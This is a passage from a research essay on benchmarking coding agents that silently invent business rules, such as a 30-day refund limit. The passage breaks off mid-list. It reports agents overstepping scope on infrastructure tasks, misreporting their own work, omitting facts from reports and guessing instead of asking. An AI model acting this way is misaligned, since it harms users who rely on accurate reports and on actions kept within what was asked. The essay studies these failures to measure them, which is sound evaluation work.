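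A general request to look for problems seems to work much worse than a systematic review of each condition. Mitsui gave a model the specification, tests and code for ten tasks and asked where the code might diverge from what the user intended. The model identified the decision the requirement left open in only 4 of 30 reviews. When it reviewed the requirement instead, it identified the decision in all 30, but it listed a median of seven points per review, and only 17% of them concerned that decision. Mitsui didn't test a condition-by-condition review, so the advantage of that method is plausible but unmeasured.

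Most work on checking code against requirements starts from the requirements, not the code. Zhou, Towey and Chen (2026), in *LLM-Based Static Verification of Code Against Natural-Language Requirements*, extract rules from the requirements for a car's WiFi system and then look for each rule in the code. This method can find rules missing from the code, but it would not find the shop's 30-day limit, because no rule in the requirements would prompt a search for it.

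The extracted rules differed between runs even at temperature 0, the setting that minimizes randomness in a model's output, so the researchers merged the results of up to three runs. They attribute the few disputed findings to incomplete records of which code implements which requirement. A benchmark can avoid part of this problem by giving its graders exactly the files the agent received.

Tracing can miss rules that don't look like conditions. A flat 10% fee is a multiplication, and a database query can exclude sale items without an `if` statement. Tracing will also return many technical checks, such as whether a value is empty, which somebody has to discard. If a language model does the tracing, it can add mistakes of its own.

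The two approaches work well together. After finding a constant of 30 in the code, the grader can probe days 29 and 31 to confirm that the code enforces the limit rather than leaving it in an unused function. Fang and colleagues' plugin does something similar for unresolved choices. A model writes an alternative version of the code and a test that should pass on the delivered version and fail on the alternative.

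### Comparing repeated runs

If a request doesn't specify the refund period, ten attempts might produce different periods. The grader can run the agent several times in separate sessions, execute the resulting programs on the same inputs and group the programs whose outputs always match. More than one group suggests a gap in the requirements. For example, if six programs impose a 30-day limit and four impose none, a cancellation on day 45 will separate them. The method needs varied inputs, but no reference answer or list of suspicious fields.

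There is good evidence that unclear requests can produce such differences. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) tested models on 5,216 ambiguous versions of 1,304 programming tasks and found that the models often wrote incompatible programs for the same prompt. According to Mitsui's summary of the paper, two programs from one model behaved differently on 28% of inputs, and two programs from different models on 57%.

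But programs can also disagree because one has a bug. ClarifyGPT, an earlier method, asks the user a question when sampled programs behave differently. In Fang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-5-mini, it asked 37% of the key questions, but only 14% of the questions it asked matched a key question. If programs disagree about day 45 when the rule is missing but agree when it is restored in the complete twin, the missing rule is the likely cause.

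Agreement is much harder to interpret. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, tested whether unclear tasks reliably lead to varied programs. They sampled programs one at a time and stopped as soon as one behaved differently from the first. If none did within the budget, usually ten samples, they classed the task as collapsed. If those samples also all failed the benchmark's tests, they called it "detrimental semantic collapse".

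One task from MBPP, a set of short Python problems, is to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote code that returned the largest number, including decimals, but the tests required the largest integer. The description doesn't settle which is right, and comparing the model's repeated answers doesn't reveal the ambiguity.

Across three models, detrimental collapse affected about 3% of HumanEval tasks, 10% to 16% of MBPP tasks and 18% to 32% of LiveCodeBench tasks in their original form. The rate was 23% to 55% on versions of MBPP that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory.

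LiveCodeBench tasks are competition problems, so a model may fail the same way every time because the problem is hard rather than because it settled on one reading of an unclear description. This fits the finding that the LiveCodeBench rate barely changed when the descriptions were less complete. The MBPP results are stronger evidence about gaps in the descriptions, because the rate rose sharply when the descriptions became less clear.

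More samples help, but slowly. Suppose all $k$ samples agree. To conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that the chance of a different program on the next run is at most $\epsilon$, the grader needs

$$k = \left\lceil \frac{\log \delta}{\log(1-\epsilon)} \right\rceil$$

If ten samples all match, we can rule out with 95% confidence only alternatives that would appear in more than about 26% of runs. Lowering that threshold below 1% takes about 300 samples. For 378 MBPP tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Richter and Papadakis estimate that this would raise the cost from $1.30 to more than $391. Repeating full agent runs on a shop's codebase would cost far more. If the model would write 30 days every time, no number of samples would reveal the gap.

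Using different agents probably helps, but it doesn't make the attempts independent. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) compared 48 programs that agents had written from one specification for a missile-launch decision. The agents used different models, harnesses and programming languages. Over a million random inputs, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected from independent failures. Ron and colleagues traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. These were errors rather than invented domain rules, but different agents could similarly share a habit of writing 30-day limits.

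Deliberately writing programs that behave differently is more reliable than waiting for differences to appear. In Mitsui's method, a model names the open decisions in a request and, for each one, writes two programs that resolve it differently. The method keeps an input only if the two programs produce different outputs on it. With each of two models, this yielded such an input for 37 of 40 tasks. Of those 37 inputs, 34 were usable as tests of the intended decision with one model and 36 with the other. The grader can then run the delivered code on such an input to see which choice the agent made. The method still depends on the model naming the right decision.

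### DevIntent and missing constraints

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measure how often code passes its stated test but violates what the developer wanted. They took 49 problems from HumanEval+, an extended version of HumanEval, and removed constraints from each description. A visible test checks what remains, and one to three hidden tests check the removed constraints. For each problem, the Intent Violation Rate (IVR) is

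$$\text{IVR} = \frac{n_{\text{violating}}}{n_{\text{stated passed}}}$$

Each model wrote five solutions per problem. The score for each problem is the fraction of solutions passing the visible test that fail at least one hidden test. The overall score is the average across problems where at least one solution passed the visible test.

| Model | Passed the visible test | IVR | 95% confidence interval |
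|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.3% | 54.5% | 40.4–68.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 92.7% | 63.5% | 50.0–76.5% |

On 45 of 47 problems, either all of Claude's passing solutions violated the intent or none did. The same was true of GPT-4.1 on 42 of 46. This consistency resembles semantic collapse, although five samples per problem are too few to rule out a less common reading.

These figures don't measure how often agents invent rules. For example, one shortened prompt asks for a function that swaps the case of each letter and leaves other characters unchanged. The constraint removed from the prompt was to reverse any string with no letters. All five of Claude's solutions failed the hidden test, which expects "1234" to become "4321". A function that returns "1234" unchanged does what the prompt asks, but fails the test because it lacks a rule the developer wanted, not because the agent added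 one.

The same scoring could reward an invented rule. If the only hidden test for the shop's 45-day limit is a cancellation on day 46, code with no limit fails, but code with an invented 30-day limit passes.

DevIntent would need different hidden tests to count rules that agents add. The tests should compare pairs of cases that differ only in a field the request doesn't make relevant, instead of checking for the removed constraint. A solution would count in the numerator if the outcome differed within a pair, no source or convention supported the difference, and the agent hadn't disclosed it. The denominator could stay the same, since it limits the measure to code that otherwise appears to work.

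The validation would have to change too. Haing and colleagues ran HumanEval+'s reference solutions to confirm that correct code scores zero, which exposed faulty tests for two of the 49 problems. They had already found faults in nine others by checking that the shortened prompt alone was enough to pass the visible test. A benchmark of additions should instead run a solution that implements only the supported rules and confirm that no probe flags it. This works for the refund period, where the code can omit a limit, but not for a gap where any code has to choose a policy.

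A benchmark can also measure both kinds of error if it keeps their tests separate. Onagh and Nayebi label each hidden test with one type of failure, with separate labels for omitted constraints and unsupported assumptions. They then divide the failures of each type by the number of tests for that type, so a type with many tests doesn't dominate the result.

### Detecting guesses from actions

An agent's guess may also appear in what it does to a system. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with UnderSpecBench, a benchmark of infrastructure tasks such as deleting old branches, rolling back releases and silencing alerts. It has 69 task families, each based on a documented incident, a known vulnerability or the documented behaviour of a tool. Each family has 32 versions of its instruction, making 2,208 prompts in total. The versions vary in how clearly they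 state the action, how precisely they identify the target and how much damage a mistake could do, but the environment and the correct action stay the same.

The grader compares the system before and after the run. For every task, Ji and colleagues define which objects the agent should change and which it must leave alone. A run is a *safe success* if the agent performs the intended action and nothing more. It is a *wrong target* if the agent changes another object, and *overscope* if the action is broader or more destructive than necessary. A run with either or both violations is an *overstep*.

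| Harness and model | Safe success (% of all runs) | Overstep (% of all runs) | Overstep (% of runs with an action) | Asked the user (% of all runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.8 | 27.9 | 58 | 38.3 |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 25.3 | 32.2 | 56 | 10.5 |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek V4 | 36.8 | 46.3 | 56 | 1.7 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.4 | 27.0 | 56 | 44.5 |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 15.5 | 32.6 | 68 | 31.8 |

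The abstract reports that 55.8% to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but that range covers only runs in which the agent acted. The share of all runs is 27.0% to 46.3%. Both ranges are high, though most of the prompts are deliberately unclear and the agents ran without a human approval step.

Unclear targets hurt performance the most. Among runs where the agent acted, the share of safe successes fell from 67.9% when the instruction named a unique target to 8.6% when it was least specific. The risk of damage hardly affected whether agents acted. They did so in 65.5% of low-risk runs and 64.0% of high-risk runs.

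These results are good evidence that agents guess when they could ask, but choosing the wrong target is different from inventing a domain rule. Deleting the wrong branch is a single mistake, whereas an invented refund limit applies to every later customer. The scoring also gives full credit to an agent that guesses the right target from a vague instruction.

Comparing database states is still useful for finding invented rules. After running a refund, a grader can compare the shop's whole database with its state before the refund, instead of checking only the payment. If the refund function also closed the customer's account or blocked future orders, the grader will find a rule that a test of the refund amount would miss.

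## Scoring invented rules, questions and declared assumptions

A grader who finds a 30-day limit in the delivered code has to check the agent's messages to see whether the agent declared the limit or invented it silently. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) uses counts and fixed lists of strings to make this kind of check for other behaviours, comparing what an agent changed on disk with what it told the user. In one test, the user insisted on something that the repository's documentation contradicted. In six replies each, Claude Code never went along without mentioning the contradiction, while Codex went along silently every time. The sample is small, but agents seem to differ a lot in what they disclose.

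### Outcomes for a gap task

Each run on the gap version of the refund task gets one of four labels:

| Outcome | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Asked | Asks how long customers have to cancel, and waits for the answer before writing the rule |
| Declared | Builds a 30-day limit and tells the owner that it chose the limit |
| Deferred | Leaves the period as a setting with no default, so cancellation doesn't work until somebody fills it in |
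| Invented | Builds a 30-day limit and doesn't tell the owner |

Some runs fit more than one category and need a tie-breaking rule. An agent might ask about the period, then build a 30-day limit without waiting for an answer or mentioning the limit. That run belongs under "invented", because the owner will expect their answer to set the limit. An agent that leaves the setting empty and tells the owner to choose a value has in effect asked. "Deferred" then covers only agents that leave the setting empty without saying so. They haven't made the owner's decision, but the owner learns that one is needed only when the feature fails to work. A setting that defaults to 30 days is not a deferral, because the code enforces 30 days until somebody changes it.

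A run that omits the time check and doesn't mention the period fits none of the four labels. It needs a fifth, "no rule added", which applies only to gaps where the code can work without a rule.

In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) use similar labels for deep research agents, which search the web and write long reports. They removed details such as the time period or population from research questions, and sorted the runs into Ask, Assume and Unaware. Unaware was the most common label for all three agents they tested. When the agents recognized a gap, they usually stated an assumption instead of asking.

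Their labels draw on the agent's reasoning as well as its final answer, so an assumption that the user never saw could count as stated. A benchmark of invented rules should score only what reaches the user. It also doesn't need to establish whether the agent noticed the gap, because an agent that notices the missing period in its reasoning and then writes 30 days without telling the user has still invented a rule.

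Stating an assumption did not make the research reports better. In three of four conditions, quality fell further in the Assume runs than in the Unaware runs. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents recognize the more serious gaps and can fill the milder ones by guessing, which would produce this pattern even if stating assumptions does no harm. Comparing the quality of solutions with stated and unstated assumptions is therefore misleading unless the solutions are for the same task.

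Tests help little in assigning these labels. In one small experiment, agents had to add an "expedite" priority to a system with a returns queue and a warehouse queue, and neither the request nor the code settled whether the priority applied to both. In five of nine runs, the agent asked and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, applying the priority to returns only in two runs and to both queues in two, yet all four versions passed the full test suites. Nine runs on one task can't establish how often agents guess. The experiment also required agents to ask, so it couldn't credit an agent that built one version and declared its choice.

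### What makes a flag valid

An agent could try to protect itself by ending every message with "please check the business rules before going live". The owner learns nothing from that, so a valid flag has to meet three conditions:

1. It names the decision, such as how long customers have to cancel.
2. It gives at least two options or the rule the agent chose.
3. It reaches the user.

For the refund period, a grader might judge these examples as follows:

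| What the agent writes | Valid? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| "Should cancellations end after 14 days, after 30 days or never?" | Yes | Names the decision and the options |
| "I assumed customers can cancel for 30 days after ordering." | Yes | Gives the chosen rule |
| "I made reasonable assumptions about refunds." | No | The owner can't tell what they are |
| "I added a refund period." | No | Names the decision but not the rule |
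| "30 days is my assumption" (only in a code comment) | No | The owner may never open the file |

A question doesn't have to list its options if they are obvious. "How many days do customers have to cancel?" is valid because any number would answer it, while "Are there any rules for cancellations?" is too vague. A declaration also has to match the code. If the agent reports a 30-day limit and the code enforces 14 days, the owner still doesn't know the real rule. Such mismatches are plausible because agents often misreport their own work. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, analysed 20,574 real sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to something the agent did. In 22.58% of those episodes, the agent reported its own work inaccurately.

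There is good evidence for requiring more than a mention. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured how much a reader can learn from an agent's reports. They had agents work on 37 issues from SWE-bench Verified in four steps: investigate, fix, test and assess the remaining risks. A language model then wrote questions about what had happened, such as which attempts failed and which risks remained, and another model instance answered them from different parts of the record:

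| What the reader saw | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Latest report only | 23.9 |
| All the agent's reports | 52.0 |
| Full terminal display | 73.6 |
| Full record, including the agent's reasoning | 92.7 |

When asked directly, the agents answered 93.6% of the questions, so they had the information but left it out of their reports. The gap between the reports and the full record was 34.8 points even when the fix succeeded and the agents were explicitly asked to assess risks.

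Two people labeled a sample of facts that readers had failed to recover from the reports. By their labels, 55% and 59% of the gap came from facts that the reports mentioned without enough detail. In one case, an agent reported testing with a fake database program but didn't identify its two test scripts or explain what each did. Adding a bare mention of a missing fact to the reports left readers' scores almost unchanged (−0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1), while adding evidence raised them by 0.189 compared with the bare mention. That evidence sometimes contained much of the answer's wording, which probably inflates the gain.

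These results concern facts about the work, not business rules in particular, and the readers were language models. The same model also wrote the questions, answered them and did much of the grading. A separate pipeline built on DeepSeek produced a similar gap of 39.8 points, so the result doesn't seem to depend on one model. The result suggests that an owner who read "I added a refund period" would be about as uninformed as one who received no message.

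An agent may mention an assumed 30-day limit in a progress update but leave it out of its closing message. A strict benchmark would require declared assumptions to appear in the closing message, where the owner is most likely to look. A question that stops the work can come at any point, because the owner has to see it before work can continue.

Code comments are the most debatable case. A comment stays next to the rule, and a developer who reviews every line will see it. But a shop owner who asked for a refund feature probably won't read the code, and even a developer may miss one comment in a large change. The benchmark can settle this by specifying who the user is and what they read. If the user reviews pull requests, a note in the pull request's description counts. By default, a rule declared only in a comment should count as invented, but these rules should also be counted separately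 so that readers can see how much this choice affects the scores.

### Needless flags in the complete twin

In the complete twin, a flag about the 45-day limit or anything else the task already settles is unnecessary. However, the twin may still have gaps that its author missed. If the agent asks whether sale items qualify for a refund and nothing in the task settles it, the flag is legitimate, and the author should fix the task.

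Counting flags in the twin also discourages agents from listing dozens of assumptions in the hope that one will match the gap. The main measure should be the share of twin runs with at least one needless flag, because it is comparable to the share of gap runs with a valid flag. This share treats one needless flag the same as ten, so the benchmark should also report the average number of needless flags per twin run. ClarEval (Li et al.) includes a related measure, the average number of turns an agent takes to clarify a task, which penalizes redundant questions.

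### A worked score

Suppose an agent does 100 runs on gap versions and 100 on their complete twins. In the gap runs, it asks 30 times, declares an assumption 15 times, defers the rule 5 times and invents a rule 50 times. No run leaves the rule out altogether. In the twin runs, it raises needless flags 12 times. The main measures are:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Invention rate | 50 / 100 | 50% |
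| Flag recall | (30 + 15) / 100 | 45% |
| Flag precision | 45 / (45 + 12) | 79% |
| F1 | 2 × 0.79 × 0.45 / (0.79 + 0.45) | 0.57 |
| Recall minus needless-flag rate | 0.45 − 0.12 | 0.33 |

The invention rate is the most direct measure, but it doesn't count needless flags. Flag recall scores asking and declaring the same, and each of the five deferred rules lowers it as much as each of the 50 invented ones.

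Flag precision depends on how many tasks have gaps. In *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, Matsnev (2026) calculates precision, recall and F1 for shopping and household agents on benchmarks where half the tasks are underspecified. That proportion is convenient for testing but may be far from the proportion in real use. If only 100 of 1,000 requests had a gap, the agent in the example would raise 45 valid flags and 108 needless ones. Its precision would fall from 79% to 29%, even though its behaviour had not changed.

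F1 has a worse problem because it can reward an agent for flagging every run. Such an agent has 100% recall and 50% precision on this benchmark, for an F1 of 0.67. That is higher than the 0.57 in the example, even though the agent doesn't distinguish complete requests from incomplete ones. HiL-Bench's Ask-F1 is less vulnerable to this because it counts individual questions instead of runs.

Recall minus the needless-flag rate, known as Youden's index, gives a score of zero to an agent that always flags, and it doesn't depend on the mix of tasks. But very different agents can get the same score. An agent with 95% recall and a 62% needless-flag rate gets 0.33, as does one with 33% recall and no needless flags, though the first is tiring to work with and the second misses two thirds of the gaps.

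### When asking is worth the cost

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use a standard rule from decision theory to decide when an agent should ask the user a question. The agent should ask only if the expected improvement in the result outweighs the burden on the user. They identify three factors: how ambiguous the request is, how much harm a wrong action would do and how much effort the question demands.

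For a single missing rule, the derivation is short. Let $U$ be the value of software with the right rule, $p$ the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong, and $L$ the loss if it is. Without asking, the expected value is $U - pL$. With a correct answer, it is $U$. The answer is therefore worth

$$U - (U - pL) = pL$$

If asking incurs a loss of $c$, the agent should ask when $pL > c$, assuming the client answers correctly and the agent implements the answer correctly.

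Dong and colleagues tested the general rule in guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping. It matched or beat the best manually tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. Those settings have few possible actions, with known payoffs, whereas a coding agent would have to estimate both $p$ and $L$ itself.

A declared assumption can still be wrong, but the owner can correct it sooner, which lowers $L$. Suppose the agent's guess about the refund period has a 40% chance of being wrong. A wrong rule takes 5 hours to fix if the owner discovers it later and 1 hour if the agent declared it. Answering a question takes 15 minutes.

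| Route | Calculation | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Build and declare | 0.4 × 1 hour | 24 minutes |
| Build silently | 0.4 × 5 hours | 2 hours |

Asking is best here, and declaring is a close second. With these figures, asking is better than a silent guess when the chance of error is above 5%, and better than a declared assumption when it is above 25%. Declaring is almost always better than guessing silently, because even if the owner spends a minute reading the declaration, the chance of error only has to exceed about 0.4%.

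The costs in the example are made up, but there is good reason to expect a silent mistake to do more harm. Fang and colleagues point out that later development may build on an unnoticed assumption, so each further change makes the correction harder. The sessions Tang and colleagues studied include many mistakes of this general kind. In 26.95% of the episodes, the agent had misread what the developer wanted, and 44.10% of those cases involved an underspecified instruction. In one of them, the developer asked for pagination and got infinite scrolling instead of separate pages.

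About 90% of episodes required extra effort from developers and reduced their trust, but caused no irreversible damage. However, Tang and colleagues could count a problem only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. A refund limit may go unnoticed for months, unlike infinite scrolling, which a developer notices immediately, so these figures are weak evidence of how much harm hidden business rules cause.

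The time lost by asking a question also varies. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) separates the disruption to the user, the time it takes to answer and the effect of delaying the task. One of its examples is a coding agent that is building a checkout and needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. If the refund question also lost 30 minutes by holding up the work, asking would lose 45 minutes in total, and declaring an assumption would lose less. If the agent could work on something else in the meantime, the delay might lose almost no time. In the paper's model, having other work to do can therefore make it better to ask sooner.

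They also show that the best choice depends on the user's other agents. When several agents share one person's attention, a question that is worthwhile on its own may delay a more urgent one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites earlier research in which how disruptive an interruption was depended on when it came. A benchmark with a single agent and a fixed penalty per question leaves out both factors. That is acceptable for comparing agents, but a company can't use such a score to decide how often its own agents should ask.

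An agent that searches the files before asking also has to decide when to stop searching. In Wang and colleagues' model, each failed search makes it less likely that the files contain the answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the refund period is somewhere in the shop's files, and a search finds it 80% of the time when it is there. The first search has a 40% chance of success. If it fails, a second search has only a 13% chance, so asking looks much better than it did before.

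An assistant can reasonably act before asking questions if its mistakes are easy enough to correct. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) compared two versions of a question-answering task. In the first, the assistant's answer was final. In the second, a simulated user could correct it. The paper's method, which estimates the value of both questions and corrections, asked fewer questions in the second version. It also needed fewer questions and corrections in total.

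This supports declared assumptions but not silent ones. The simulated user could catch a mistake because it saw the whole answer and knew what it should contain. A shop owner who looks at a working cancel button cannot see the 30-day limit unless the agent mentions it.

### Credit for a lucky guess

If the shop's real limit is 30 days and the agent silently writes 30 days, it arguably deserves full credit, because the owner gets the right software without answering any questions. A good guess may also reflect real knowledge of how shops work, and a benchmark that ignores this could favour an agent that asks about everything over one that understands the business.

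The argument against giving full credit for a correct silent guess is that the agent would have written the same code for a shop with a different limit. If 60% of shops use 30 days, an agent that always writes 30 days is right for those shops and gives the other 40% a wrong rule without telling the owners. In the cost example, a silent guess with those odds loses 2 hours on average, even though correct guesses lose none. Full credit would reward agents for knowing the most common default, and in tasks where the owner has never set a limit, no guess is correct.

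The arguments against giving credit for a match seem stronger for the main score, so an undeclared 30-day limit should count as invented even when it matches the real limit. A separate column can record how often the agent's choices matched the client's, which credits business knowledge without excusing the missing declaration. An agent that is nearly certain of the rule loses little, because a one-line declaration avoids the "invented" label.

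### One score or several

A single score is easier to use than separate measures, because buyers want to rank agents and reinforcement learning needs a single reward. If a benchmark publishes only separate measures, people will combine them anyway, probably choosing the weights less carefully than its designers would.

Expected cost is a natural way to combine them. With the prices above, and treating a deferred rule like a late question that takes 15 minutes to settle, the agent in the worked score would cost its users the following:

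| Outcome | Runs | Cost per run | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 30 | 15 minutes | 7.5 hours |
| Declared | 15 | 24 minutes | 6 hours |
| Deferred | 5 | 15 minutes | 1.25 hours |
| Invented | 50 | 2 hours | 100 hours |
| Needless flag in the twin | 12 | 15 minutes | 3 hours |

The total is 117.75 hours, and invented rules account for 85% of it. The total for an agent that asks one question in every run would be only 50 hours. But if only 100 of 1,000 requests had a gap, the ranking would reverse without any change in either agent's behavior. The first agent's total would be about 142 hours, and the total for the agent that always asks would be 250 hours.

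A hobby project and a payment system would also need different weights for invented rules, questions and declared assumptions, so no single set will suit everyone. Huang and colleagues found a related problem in AM-Bench. Rankings of models and harnesses changed depending on whether the measure was completion, success or consistency across repeated runs, and those that did better on tasks with complete information didn't always do better when information was missing.

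A short profile is therefore the better main result: the share of gap runs with each outcome, the needless-flag rate, and the share of runs that pass the hidden tests. The last is needed because an agent that never delivers working code can have a low invention rate. A benchmark can add an expected penalty if it publishes its penalties and its assumed mix of complete and incomplete requests, so that users can substitute their own.

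### Repeated runs and confidence intervals

An agent may ask about the refund period in one run and invent it in the next, so each task needs several runs. The average invention rate doesn't show how consistent the agent is across those runs. For example, two agents that run every task four times could both invent a rule in half of their runs. One might do so in all four runs on half the tasks and never on the rest, while the other does so in two runs on every task.

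*BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents for business software, uses a measure called pass^k that separates these cases. It is the chance that $k$ runs drawn from the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks. With $n$ runs on a task, of which $c$ succeed, the value for that task is

$$\frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

If a run succeeds when the agent doesn't invent a rule, the first agent has a 50% chance of succeeding twice in a row, and the second has a chance of $\binom{2}{2} / \binom{4}{2}$, or about 17%. The first agent's behaviour is easier to predict, and its developers could study the specific kinds of gap where it fails.

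Repeated runs on the same task also provide less evidence than the same number of runs on different tasks. In a pilot for *ClawsBench* (2026), which tests office agents, the correlation between runs on the same task was 0.48. With $m$ runs per task and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent runs by a factor of

$$1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

For 20 tasks with five runs each, the factor is 1 + 4 × 0.48, or 2.92, so the 100 runs provide about as much information as 34 independent ones. If the invention rate is 50%, treating all the runs as independent gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 60%. Accounting for the correlation widens the interval to about 33% to 67%. Spreading the 100 runs over 50 tasks, with two runs each, would narrow it to about 38% to 62%.

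The correlation could be even higher for invented rules. In nearly every case in DevIntent, either all or none of a model's working solutions to a problem violated the developer's intent. If invented rules are that consistent, extra runs on the same task add almost no information, and most of the budget should go to writing more tasks.

*ClawsBench* handles the correlation by averaging the runs for each task, then randomly resampling the tasks with replacement 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the resulting averages forms the confidence interval. A benchmark with complete twins should keep each gap version and its twin together when resampling, because they share the same code and business rules. *EpiBench* (2026), a benchmark for biological data analysis, also averages the runs for each task but then uses a t distribution, which allows for the extra uncertainty in a small sample.

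With few tasks, confidence intervals based on the t distribution seem safer than those from random resampling. In a simulation for *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), 95% intervals from resampling contained the true value only 91% of the time with 12 cases and 92% with 15. A t interval that accounted for the grouping contained it 93% to 95% of the time.

Neither method works well when every task has the same result. If an agent invents no rules in 20 tasks with one run each, redrawing the tasks always gives 0%, as if there were no uncertainty. However, the exact one-sided 95% upper limit on the true rate is 14%.

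*BC-Bench* calculates its intervals from the overall scores of five complete runs, so they show how much the score would vary if the agent repeated the same tasks. They don't show how the agent would do on new tasks, which is what a company usually wants to know. Even an interval calculated over tasks doesn't account for graders' mistakes in labeling the runs, which need a separate correction.

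## Hidden tests that require unstated details

A benchmark's hidden tests can reward invention. If a test requires a value, name or message that the task never gives, an agent passes only by making the same choice as the original programmer. Such a test is overspecified because it rejects correct solutions that use a reasonable alternative.

Benchmarks have to hide some tests, since an agent that could read them all could write code that passes only those tests. *Relic* (2026) distinguishes test instances, which a benchmark may hide, from requirements, which it should publish. If the task is to read any valid JSON file, a benchmark can fairly use a JSON file the agent has never seen. If the task mentions only JSON and CSV, a test that also requires YAML is unfair. A test that accepts only one exact log message is also unfair if the task just requires the program to log an error.

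Benchmarks built like SWE-bench are prone to testing for unstated details because their tests come from the change that fixed the issue. The programmers wrote those tests to confirm their own fix, after choosing its names, messages and return values.

### The "0-0-0" test in django-16667

The SWE-bench Verified task django-16667 concerns `SelectDateWidget`, a part of the Python web framework Django that lets people enter a date by choosing a year, month and day. Slak's bug report, *SelectDateWidget can crash with OverflowError*, shows that a web address containing the year 1234567821345678 crashes the server. The widget passes the submitted numbers to Python's `datetime.date`, which raises an `OverflowError` when a number is that large, and nothing catches the error. Slak explains the cause but doesn't specify what the widget should return instead.

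At least two fixes are reasonable:

| Returned for year 1234567821345678, month 1, day 1 | Stops the crash? | Passes the hidden test? |
|---|---|---|
| `"0-0-0"` | Yes | Yes |
| `"1234567821345678-1-1"` | Yes | No |

Aggarwal and Hu (2026) point out in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* that the widget already returns the submitted values for other invalid dates. Neither string is a valid date, so the form should reject the input either way.

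The required string, "0-0-0", probably represents a date with nothing selected, since the widget uses 0 as its empty value, according to Django's *HTML5 required validation does not work for SelectDateWidget* (2018). An agent that read the widget's code might think of this string, but the code gives at least as good a reason to return the submitted values. Slak attached a patch to his report, so Django's maintainers could read the details in code, but an agent in SWE-bench gets the report's text without the patch.

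The return value here is a coding choice rather than a domain rule, but the same kind of test can reward an invented rule. For example, an agent that makes up a 30-day limit can pass a hidden test that checks for a refusal on day 46.

### Ding's audit of specification-oracle gaps

In software testing, an oracle is whatever decides whether a program's output is correct, which here means the hidden tests. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, uses the term "specification-oracle gap" for information that the tests require but the task description omits, such as a constant's name, a module's path or an exact message. The original programmer has already decided these details but nobody has told the agent, whereas in a requirements gap the decision may still be open.

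Ding built a static audit, which reads the tests without running them and works in five programming languages. For every scored test, it finds the names, file paths and literal values that the test depends on, then classifies each one. The important ones are those that the task doesn't state and the agent couldn't infer. For example, if a test for the shop calls `cancel_order`, and neither the request nor the existing code mentions that name, an agent that names its function `refund_order` will fail.

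On data held out from development, about 11% of the audit's flags were false alarms, and it missed about 7% of the real gaps (89.2% precision, 92.9% recall). It can therefore find most affected tasks, but somebody should check the flags before changing anything. An audit of names, paths and values could also miss a test that uses familiar names but requires unstated behaviour, such as one that requires `cancel_order` to refuse shipped orders.

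Ding applied the audit to SWE-Milestone, a benchmark with 98 graded milestones and 35 published runs. In 25 of the milestones, at least one test depends on a name or path that the agent could neither read nor infer. Build units (code and tests that compile together) with such a dependency failed in 80.6% of runs, versus 48.4% for comparable units without one.

This difference doesn't prove that missing names caused the failures, because units that introduce new names may also be harder in other ways. Ding's other experiment tested this more directly by withholding a single hidden name from the known-correct reference solution. In 126 of 128 cases, the unit's tests no longer compiled. An agent that guesses one name wrong can therefore fail every test in the unit, including tests of behaviour that the task describes clearly.

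Removing the affected tests barely changed the leaderboard's ranking, presumably because they had lowered most agents' scores by similar amounts. However, the tests did shift scores within individual repositories, and they favoured agents that reproduce the original project's names, which some agents may know from training. A measure of invention needs accurate scores as well as a stable ranking, because a finding such as "this agent invents a rule in half of its runs" depends on the score.

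The frequency of these gaps seems to depend on how a benchmark is built. Ding audited four more benchmarks and found gaps in a third or more of the tasks where the task descriptions were release notes or language-model summaries, but in almost none where the builders had screened the tasks or written them for their tests.

*SWE-Duel* (2026) gives similar evidence. In this benchmark, one agent plants a bug and writes a hidden test for it, and another tries to repair the code. Two of the researchers examined 50 of the 158 attempts that failed only the hidden bug test and found that three were legitimate repairs. One of these repairs correctly rejected a login token but raised `ErrTokenUnverifiable`, while the test accepted only `ErrTokenRequiredClaimMissing`.

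Newly written tests still need checking. *BackendForge* (2026), a benchmark of backend services, uses a review agent to compare proposed tests with the visible specification and reject those that require behaviour the specification doesn't uniquely support. Overinterpreting the task was one of the most common reasons for rejection, so test writers evidently invent requirements too.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro

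In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) recommended that developers move to SWE-bench Pro, because flawed tests and training leakage had made Verified unreliable. SWE-bench Pro has longer tasks, and people wrote its requirements and interface descriptions specifically to make the tasks clearer. By July, after auditing its 731 public tasks, OpenAI had withdrawn the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes the audit:

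1. An automated filter examined each task's instructions, its tests and models' attempts to solve it. It flagged 286 tasks.
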